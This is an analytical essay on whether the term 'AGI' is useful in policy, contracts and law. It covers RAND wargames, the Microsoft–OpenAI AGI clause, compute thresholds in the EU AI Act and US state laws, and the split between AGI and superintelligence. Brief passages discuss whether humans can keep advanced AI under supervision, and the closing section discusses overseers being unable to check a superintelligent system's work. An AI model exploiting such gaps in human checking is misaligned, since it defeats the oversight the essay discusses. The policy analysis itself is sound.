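The best evidence that definitions affect advice comes from wargames at RAND, an American nonprofit that does research for policymakers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, intelligence reports reveal that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

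The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to cut short its usual procedures.

Suppose two advisers read the same intelligence report that China has a three-month lead in developing AGI. One understands AGI as a system that takes over AI research and improves itself every month, so she thinks the lead could be permanent and wants to alert the president immediately. The other understands it as a very good remote office worker, so he sees no emergency in a lead of the size that technology companies often gain and lose.

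*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report that has the same title but covers a different scenario, describes the format of the games. Each game lasts two hours, requires no preparation and has ten to sixteen players, whom RAND chooses for their careers and knowledge. The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched it then search the notes for the judgements on which the players' advice depended. If all six runs of Two Moonshots followed this format, between 60 and 96 people took part.

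Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with Two Moonshots. But the mix of players in these games can vary a lot. In the companion scenario, a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, some groups included former deputy secretaries and other senior officials. In one of the four runs, though, eleven of the twelve players were analysts.

The larger limitation is that nobody assigned the definitions. A player who already feared China might have chosen a definition that made AGI sound decisive, and the fear would then explain both the definition and the advice. The scenario also made the meaning of AGI unusually important, because a company's claim to have built it was half of the crisis. A better experiment would give half of the groups one definition and half another, then compare their recommendations. RAND could probably run one, since its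 team had already run 52 games across nine scenarios when Girven described the programme. But Girven gives the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and the team did not design the games to measure how definitions affect recommendations.

Some of the players' disagreements had little to do with definitions. Predd and colleagues report that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or counter Chinese progress, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

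In a later RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the result in stronger terms. They date the games to 2024 and write that recommendations "varied dramatically" with the players' definitions and the lead time they thought they had. Language models drafted most of that report, and RAND researchers checked and revised it. The more cautious account from the people who ran the games is more reliable.

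Sarma and colleagues also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. An agreed definition would remove some confusion, but policymakers could not count on it to produce agreement. Toner's fourth premise is therefore plausible, and the wargames give it some support, but they do not show how much of the trouble comes from the term "AGI".

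### Objections that would survive a better definition

If everyone adopted the same precise definition of AGI, Toner's argument would fail, because its third premise, that speakers no longer mean the same thing by the term, would be false. No one has the authority to impose such a definition, but it would be the right kind of remedy for the problem she describes. Other critics would still have many objections to the term.

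In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen other researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits argue that AGI was a bad goal to begin with. They write mainly for other AI researchers and describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals. They say talk of AGI makes these traps worse. Salvaggio, a co-author, applied the traps to policy in the article that discusses Klein and Buchanan.

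The trap closest to Toner's argument is the "illusion of consensus", in which people share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. A minister might fund "AGI research" to improve public services, while the company that receives the money wants to automate office work. If either had described its goal plainly, they would have argued about it before signing anything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that argument is worth having, and they object to the term "AGI" because it hides a disagreement about values. They don't object to all contested concepts, and they cite work which holds that disagreement about the meaning of privacy helps the concept adapt to new technology.

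They call a related trap "presuming value-neutrality", which means treating a choice about values as a technical matter. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economically valuable work. Unpaid care for an elderly parent is valuable, but it might not count under this definition. A government that adopted the definition as a target would be taking a position on what matters, perhaps without noticing.

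In a "goal lottery", a goal wins because of luck or incentives, regardless of its merits. Economic definitions of AGI suit companies that need revenue, and benchmark definitions suit researchers who need a score to publish. Salvaggio warns policymakers against locking in such goals through what they fund or fail to regulate.

The trap most relevant to policy is "generality debt", which means relying on a flexible future tool to postpone decisions that people should make now. Salvaggio's example is that some experts are willing to use far more energy for AI in the hope that AGI will then tell us how to solve climate change. What AI has done in mathematics and physics since Salvaggio wrote makes this hope less far-fetched. But much of the difficulty in climate policy is deciding who should pay, which a much better battery would only partly settle.

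A better definition of AGI would help with the illusion of consensus, since people could see what they were agreeing to. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that some careful accounts, including Google DeepMind's levels, already avoid some of the traps, and they do not rule out better ones. But they argue that people expect so much from "intelligence" and "generality" that they will keep projecting utopias and catastrophes onto AGI, however well it is defined, and will use those visions to ask for more power and resources. They may be right, but they do not test this claim. "Advanced AI" or "superintelligence" might inflate expectations just as much.

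The critics also find the word hard to avoid. Salvaggio argued that AGI was not close by citing a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. But if researchers mean such different things by AGI, those 76% were not all rejecting the same prediction.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise an objection that no definition of AGI could answer. Their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had exploded and its use quickly changed the world. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to disagree about whether AGI has arrived. They also expect its economic effects to wait until businesses develop products, train their staff and reorganise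 their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. They therefore call a company's announcement that it has built AGI "not an actionable event", because it gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

On this view, the many definitions are "a symptom, not the disease". People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, but a definition that anyone can test in advance has to describe the system itself, and a system's properties are only loosely connected to its effects. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of medical research. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we allow it to run large experiments on people, which we should not and will not do. They argue that it would therefore be absurd to test a system alone in a laboratory to find out whether it outperforms people at their jobs. A more precise definition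 would be easier to apply, but it would not predict the system's effects any better.

This is a strong argument about jobs and economic growth, although the delay may be shorter than history suggests. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to gain much productivity from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Software can be adopted without rewiring buildings. But widespread use doesn't mean that institutions such as hospitals have reorganised their work around the technology.

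The argument is much weaker for safety. Kapoor and Narayanan claim that a declaration of AGI has no implications for safety either, and that there is no critical point at which humans can no longer stay in control. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do, and argue that people can keep an AI under supervision however capable it becomes. But some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. A model that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous even if only one person uses it. Sarma and colleagues accordingly advise governments to base safety measures on what AI can do and labour policy on its observed effects.

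Automated AI research is another case where adoption matters little, since all of it could take place inside one company. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they could be wrong about this, that self-improving AI might cause sudden changes, and that society needs early warning of it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, because a system could be AGI and far from improving itself, or close to improving itself without being AGI. Their concession means that AI development might have a milestone after all, but that AGI is the wrong name for it.

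In later work, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, but still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast society transforms. They also want more evidence on whether AI will start to improve itself.

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that did not mention AGI. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the omission. It called AGI an "arbitrary term" that might matter to people in the industry but not to national policy, which it said should focus on deploying and adopting AI on the basis of evidence.

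An arbitrary threshold, like the minimum height for a roller coaster, can still be useful if everyone can see who meets it and it is relevant to the decision. AGI currently meets neither condition. A better definition could make it clear which systems qualify, but it would not make the threshold relevant. A school deciding whether to give its pupils an AI tutor needs to know whether they will learn more with it. Knowing whether the tutor counts as AGI would hardly help the school decide, even if everyone agreed on the answer.

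### The case for keeping the word

Thirteen months after that commentary, CNAS used the term in the title of a major report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which examines how AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China. The report defines AGI loosely, as AI that reaches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, and assumes that such AI exists or soon will. It considers the choices in four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it.

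The two publications are compatible. A think tank doesn't need to choose a test score for AGI to ask what would happen if China built it first, just as a city can prepare for "a major earthquake" without choosing a magnitude. The loose term lets CNAS discuss growth, propaganda, military power and loss of control together, which would be harder in a report about a single ability.

The loose term is no longer good enough when the plan has to start. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. To act on that, an intelligence agency would have to decide whether China had AGI. CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither distinct nor observable.

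Defenders of the term "AGI" can also point to vague words that survived the kind of change Toner describes. Doctors once had little trouble applying the word "death". Then ventilators made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and doctors faced many borderline cases. People kept using the word, and legislators clarified where it applied. In 1970 Kansas passed the first American law to recognise brain death, and other states followed.

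Toner could reply that the legislators knew they needed a line to determine when doctors could stop treatment or remove organs, and when the family could bury the body. People want to use "AGI" to settle a much less orderly set of questions, including when jobs will disappear, when AI will become dangerous and whether machines have minds. No single line is likely to answer all of them. Still, the example of death shows that a fuzzy concept does not become useless just because we have reached the cases where its boundary is unclear. Its usefulness also depends on whether people need the word for the same purpose.

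Another reason to keep the term AGI is that it still distinguishes companies by what they are trying to build. One company might make a model that only generates images, while another hopes to build AGI, a single system that can do almost any job. They may use similar chips and methods, so a regulator who looked only at the technology might put them in the same category.

Toner points out that people already call systems with many uses "general-purpose AI", and jokes that this is "obviously a totally different thing" from artificial general intelligence. The joke is fair, but defenders of the term AGI are right that the two differ. AGI, at least in OpenAI's charter, describes the goal of building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A company could sell a general-purpose chatbot for years without having that goal.

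Dropping the term "AGI" could make the ambition behind it easier to overlook. OpenAI has said it wants to build systems that do most valuable work better than people. That is an extraordinary plan for a company to announce, and legislators may want to ask who agreed to it. If they dismiss AGI as a marketing word, as some critics do, they might also dismiss the plan.

Critics can answer that plain language would reveal the plan better than the term "AGI" does. "This company wants to build machines that do most jobs better than you" is harder to ignore than "this company wants to build AGI". Toner quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who complains that "bloodless" phrases such as "cognitive tasks" make people lose interest.

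Anyone who deals with these companies will still need the word, because it appears in the companies' statements of purpose. But they can quote it with each company's definition.

The last argument for keeping the term "AGI" is that people will come to dispute the meaning of any replacement too. Once a term names a famous threshold, companies have an incentive to claim they have crossed it, and their critics to raise it. "AGI" was itself partly a replacement for the ambiguous term "strong AI". One reader replied to Toner's essay that misleading definitions of ASI had already begun to appear.

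People sometimes treat a replacement term as another name for AGI. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, avoids "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI" instead, which AI as Normal Technology describes as an attempt to be more precise. Part of his description is that such AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. But Salvaggio quotes those words as Amodei's definition of AGI, in a passage about how widely such definitions vary.

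Toner accepts that superintelligence is also a fuzzy concept, and recommends it only as a way to point at something still far off, as AGI once did. For nearer changes, she would rather name the specific development, such as AI that does all AI research by itself. Companies could exaggerate that too, but it would be harder to get away with. If a company announced that AI now did all of its research, journalists could ask why it was still hiring researchers.

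## What happens when AGI is written into contracts and law

People who mean different things by "AGI" can explain themselves in a discussion. Once the term is in a contract or statute, a judge or official has to choose between the parties' readings, and the parties may gain or lose billions depending on the choice.

### What a legal definition has to do

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a good legal definition of driving too fast in a town. Drivers can check their speed on the speedometer, and police can check it with a radar gun. The limit only roughly matches the real concern, dangerous driving, because a careful driver doing 33 on an empty road breaks it and a reckless one doing 29 past a school does not. But it has lasted for decades because human reaction times have not changed.

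A legal definition of advanced AI has to pass the same tests. Companies should be able to tell in advance whether it covers them, and an official or a court should be able to check. The definition should cover roughly what lawmakers are worried about, and continue to do so as the technology changes.

It is hard to pass all four tests at once, because a number that is easy to check usually stands in for something harder to measure, and the two can diverge. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this "governance misspecification". In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined by a threshold of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that threshold. Officials had to update it six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective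 at keeping computing power from America's adversaries.

AGI has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A definition that compares machines with people should last, because people change much more slowly than chips. But a company cannot tell in advance whether its next model will qualify, and officials have no agreed way to check afterwards.

Leaving AGI undefined would not help. Courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which, according to the review, may differ from what experts mean. AGI has no single ordinary meaning. Lawmakers may still be drawn to the term, since research cited in the review found that policymakers tend to define AI by human-like performance, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function.

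### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best test of AGI as a trigger is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing power in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". Its founders had set it up as a nonprofit to build AGI for everyone's benefit, and they did not want an investor to own the result.

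The 2019 contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had built AGI. If the board had decided that a system was AGI, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not have covered it. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the board had six members, including Greg Brockman and Helen Toner. Brockman has since announced that AGI is here, and Toner has argued for dropping the term.

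Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was "unusual" to give a board such a specific decision, but he saw no legal obstacle. He expected that Microsoft's interest in profit might conflict with the nonprofit's mission and lead to a "big dispute". A judge in that dispute would have had little guidance, because the charter doesn't specify which humans or which work count. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* also asks whether anyone could measure the result before businesses use the system, or if they avoid using it for legal or ethical reasons.

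In 2023 the companies apparently tried to fill these gaps with a profit target. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes press reports that describe an agreement from that year, based on documents OpenAI gave to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this target as an addition to the old standard of outperforming humans, and notes that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

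The $100 billion threshold makes no sense as a definition of intelligence, because a company could earn that much from a very good advertising system. It makes more sense as a contract term, because it meant investors could get their full return before OpenAI cut them off. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which also came out in court, set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is close to the reported total for all the early investors.

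The $100 billion threshold was also less exact than it looks, because the reported wording concerns the *ability* to make profits rather than profits already made, which an auditor could add up. OpenAI could have argued that its newest model would earn that much over the next decade, and the two companies would then have been disputing a profit forecast.

By mid-2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were in dispute over AGI. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* summarises reports that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI's power to declare AGI gave it possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

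### From a panel of experts to a date

When the companies rewrote their agreement on October 28, 2025, they required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). One party could no longer set off the trigger on its own, which had been the most obvious flaw. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use.

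Reuters compares the problem with contracts in other industries. Catastrophe bonds use outside investors' money to pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. Early bonds had vague terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what the bond covered. Payouts from newer bonds often depend on something anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. Similarly, when one company buys another for its experimental drug, part of the price often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug by a certain date.

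Like the FDA solution, the expert panel handed the question to an outside body. But the FDA has published standards, a permanent staff and decades of earlier decisions that both parties can study before they sign. The AGI panel would have had to develop its standards during its first case. Its decision would also have determined when OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. If that revenue were $30 billion a year, each month of deliberation would be worth about $500 million to Microsoft.

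The companies did use a measurable standard elsewhere in the same agreement, for a restriction that engineers had to follow every day. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds (limits based on the amount of computation used in training).

Six months later they removed most of what still depended on AGI. OpenAI (2026) published the new terms on April 27.

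| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

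The revenue share now ends on a set date or when payments reach a cap, which GeekWire reported as $38 billion, so no panel has to decide when it ends. The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone, and Willison concluded the same. The announcement does not mention research methods, so a remnant of the clause could survive there, but none of the published terms depends on AGI any longer.

Brockman's statement in September 2026 that AGI had arrived therefore had no effect on any published term. It probably would have had none under the older versions of the clause either, because he was giving a personal opinion and they required a decision by the board or a formal declaration followed by the panel's verdict. Reuters reported that Altman had already said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition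 and the process for applying it were unchanged.

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have formally declared GPT-6 Astra to be AGI and put the claim before the panel. If the panel had agreed, OpenAI stood to save a fifth of its revenue. The panel would have had to weigh the same evidence that divides everyone else, including Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games and its failure on most of the freelance projects. Under the charter's definition, Microsoft would have had the better case in arguing that Astra was not AGI.

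Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have included another AGI trigger. In February, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the money could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone. GeekWire later found that the official filings list two events that would oblige Amazon to pay: a public offering and a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition is redacted.

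Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". This doesn't settle what the blacked-out milestone was, because a deal that continues after AGI could still include a payment triggered by reaching it. The question no longer matters much, because Amazon had invested the full $50 billion by July 31, as TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* reported from Amazon's quarterly filing. The payment isn't evidence that OpenAI had met the milestone, since the agreement also allowed Amazon to buy the shares at any time.

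Two wealthy companies with excellent lawyers and strong reasons to be precise had an AGI trigger in their contracts for seven years. They tried a definition based on work, apparently one based on profit, and a panel, and then chose fixed dates. A legislature would find it harder to remove a bad trigger, because it cannot renegotiate a statute with a single counterparty in six months.

### Official texts that name AGI

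Governments have so far mostly used "AGI" in documents where less depends on the term. In its 2024 annual report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and said they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

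A system that is as good as people in every domain would meet the first half of this definition, but only a superintelligence could meet the second. If Congress funded a programme that produced a machine able to do everything an ordinary professional can do, it could not tell from the definition whether the programme had succeeded.

Here AGI is a goal for spending, rather than a topic of study or a trigger. The commission wanted Congress to authorise the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the defence secretary to give the project's supplies the highest national priority. A loose goal is tolerable for that purpose, since the money would buy much the same chips and power stations under either half of the definition, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when to stop.

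Congress has put AGI into a statute, but in a way that avoids most of these problems. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 creates a committee of senior defence officials to prepare for advanced AI. An earlier Senate bill, listed on Congress Docket, would have called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", but the final act named it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

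AGI is still part of the committee's work. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes a policy framework for advanced AI systems, "including artificial general intelligence", and according to Lawfare, the officials are to forecast AI development and assess adversaries' progress. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) states that the defence secretary had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, that it must meet every quarter, and that its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027. These duties apply whether or not anyone has built AGI. Because the framework covers advanced systems "including" AGI, the officials can also study a worrying system without first agreeing whether it is AGI.

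The act makes AGI a topic for a committee to study, and a vague term works well for that purpose. The committee would not waste its time by studying a system just short of AGI. If the act had instead ordered the Pentagon to take control of any AGI built in the United States, a developer would have badly wanted a definition.

In 2025 the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, a group of its former presidents, published a report on governing the transition to AGI, written by an expert panel under Jerome Glenn. The report starts as a study and moves towards regulation. The panel uses AGI in the usual broad sense. It asks the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and proposes a global observatory, a system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

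A broad definition of AGI would be enough for an observatory that watches systems approach AGI and warns governments, but a certification system would need a more precise one, because someone would have to decide which products need a certificate. Under a broad definition, a company that wanted to avoid inspection could describe its product as a very capable assistant. If the countries that signed a convention each applied their own definition, a company could also escape the rules by moving to the country whose definition was hardest to meet, where its system would not count as AGI.

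### Laws that manage without the word

The main laws on advanced AI that bind companies do not mention AGI. The European Union's AI Act instead covers "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This standard is much lower than AGI. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for AI policy workers, points out that both GPT-4 and a future AGI would meet it. The Act adds stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and which could therefore cause large-scale harm.

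California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier" models. Both laws identify the most advanced models mainly by a compute threshold.

| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others the European Commission designates | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
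| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As amended, largely the same thresholds as California | Largely the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

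Brockman's announcement changed none of OpenAI's duties under these laws. Releasing Astra, a new frontier model, did create some, such as California's transparency report, but OpenAI would have owed that report whatever Brockman had called the model. The same 2023 guide quotes a specialist who was wary of language suggesting that the risks suddenly become catastrophic at one identifiable threshold, such as AGI. The three laws partly follow this advice. Their thresholds are sharp, but lawmakers set them low enough that the duties begin well before anyone needs to argue about AGI. For example, outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4 at about twice the EU's threshold, and GPT-4 scored only 27% on the ten-ability test of AGI.

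None of the three laws requires a government licence before release. The Commission can now evaluate a model if its documents are insufficient or a scientific panel raises an alert, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. But according to The Next Web, these powers apply only once a model is on the market.

### What a compute threshold can and cannot detect

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a language model, engineers often estimate it as

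training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones.

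It is much easier to know in advance whether a law applies, and to check, when the law uses a compute threshold instead of the term "AGI". A developer can calculate the total compute before buying the computing time, and an official can check the figure against records of which chips ran and for how long. Neither has to decide which humans the model should outperform.

The same example shows how poorly a fixed computation threshold can track ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from V3 with comparatively little extra computation. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the world's strongest models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Analysts at Epoch AI estimated that even OpenAI's GPT-5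 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor.

Developers can also pass on much of a large model's skill cheaply by training a smaller model on its answers, a method called distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 accounted for this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

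A threshold based on training compute also misses gains made after training. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games in one harness than in the other with the same training compute, and a model can do better when it is allowed to think for an hour instead of a minute. A specialised model that designs proteins may need far less compute than a chatbot, although some of its uses could be more dangerous.

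A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will use over 10²⁵ operations to train models that are far from the most advanced. The same thing happened with the "high-performance computers" of the 1990s.

European lawmakers dealt with both errors by making the threshold a presumption. A company above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on factors such as test results and number of users. This classifies models more accurately but makes the rules less predictable, since the developer of a small model cannot be certain that it will stay outside them. California's threshold is part of the definition, so developers there can be more certain whether the rules apply, but a model like R1 would fall outside them however capable it was.

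California's revenue test leaves another gap. It sensibly spares universities and small companies the heaviest duties, but it would also spare a start-up that raised billions from investors, sold nothing, and worked straight towards superintelligence in private, however large its model was.

The US federal government has tried selecting models by testing their abilities instead of measuring compute. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers through a classified benchmarking process, The Next Web reports. Tests of ability should match the danger better than a count of operations, and officials can update them as models improve. But developers cannot study a classified test beforehand. That is acceptable under this order because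 participation is voluntary, but it would be much harder to defend if a company could be fined for guessing wrong about whether its model is covered.

Lawmakers can also plan for revisions to a threshold, since American officials repeatedly had to revise the ones in their export controls. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but only the legislature can change them.

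## The proposal to separate AGI from superintelligence

A law can set a compute threshold without mentioning AGI, but ministers and voters still need words for how advanced AI is and how much further it may go. Sam Altman proposed using two, AGI and superintelligence, in a December 2025 podcast interview, Kantrowitz's *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (2025). He regretted that nobody had defined AGI and suggested that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. People could then turn to superintelligence, which he defined as a system that could do better than any person, "even with the assistance of AI", as President of the United States, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory.

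The last condition makes the test much harder. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a person working with a chess program could often beat the program alone. Today the person adds almost nothing. To pass Altman's test, an AI must reach the same point in running a country, so it fails if a president who consults it still governs better than it would alone.

OpenAI used a similar definition in an April 2026 policy paper. The paper leaves out the three jobs and describes superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026).

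### Three versions of the proposal

Before Altman said AGI had already arrived, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that it had come with large language models, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas explains the reasoning in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate.

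If "general" describes breadth and "super" describes level, there is a good reason to have both words. This gives the split a firmer basis than Altman did, since he mostly observed that more people now think AGI is here. But AGI would then no longer mean human-level AI. A model that did many things badly would qualify, which does not match the definition in OpenAI's charter or Google DeepMind's definition.

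The consultancy Forrester also says AGI has arrived, but for a different reason. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes GPT-6 Astra as the first of four stages. A system meets the standard for that stage if it is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is nearly the opposite of "general" and "highly autonomous". So Altman, Agüera y Arcas and Forrester could all say that AGI is here without agreeing on what had happened.

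A second version of the proposal keeps AGI for a milestone that is close but still ahead. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the term for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They think current models, though superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and one is Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel. The head of the company, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", according to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*

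Genewein and colleagues would count a system as ASI only if it could outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in about a tenth of the time. The 2010 cut-off prevents the hypothetical experts from building a superintelligence to do the work.

The third version, which is close to what Toner recommends, drops AGI altogether. It keeps only "superintelligence", as a pointer to much stronger systems.

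Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also avoid "AGI" in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They point out that programs didn't begin to play chess at a human level on any exact day, but had clearly reached that level by the time one could crush the world champion. They reserve "superintelligence" for AI so strong that no individual or real group of people could compete with it in any practically important domain.

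Altman stopped keeping to his own version of the proposal within about seven months. In July 2026 he said that AGI was "very close" and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, as reported in Chinese by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that shortly before the release of Astra he called AGI an extremely vague term, and almost called it an irrelevant marketing term. This matters because a convention about words works only if people keep to it, and Altman was this one's best-known advocate.

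### The case for two words

The most substantial argument for the split is that present and future systems pose different problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that AI far short of superintelligence can spread disinformation and widen inequality. Governments have dealt with both problems before, though not always well. The usual methods of government might not work on a superintelligence at all. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that theories of governance rest on the unstated assumption that the governors and the governed have comparable minds, and that the core requirements of governance fail when they don't. A tax inspector can uncover a fraud because she can follow what the company's accountants did. If a superintelligence kept the accounts, she might be unable to tell a fraud from an honest arrangement, even if she had every document.

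This is a good reason to think separately about the extreme case. But people may lose the ability to check AI's work in some subjects before others, so the problem can begin well before a system deserves to be called a superintelligence. Astra exposed mistakes in the graders' own solutions to Chandra and colleagues' physics problems. Nobody would call it a superintelligence for that, but the graders were already struggling to keep up in that area of physics.

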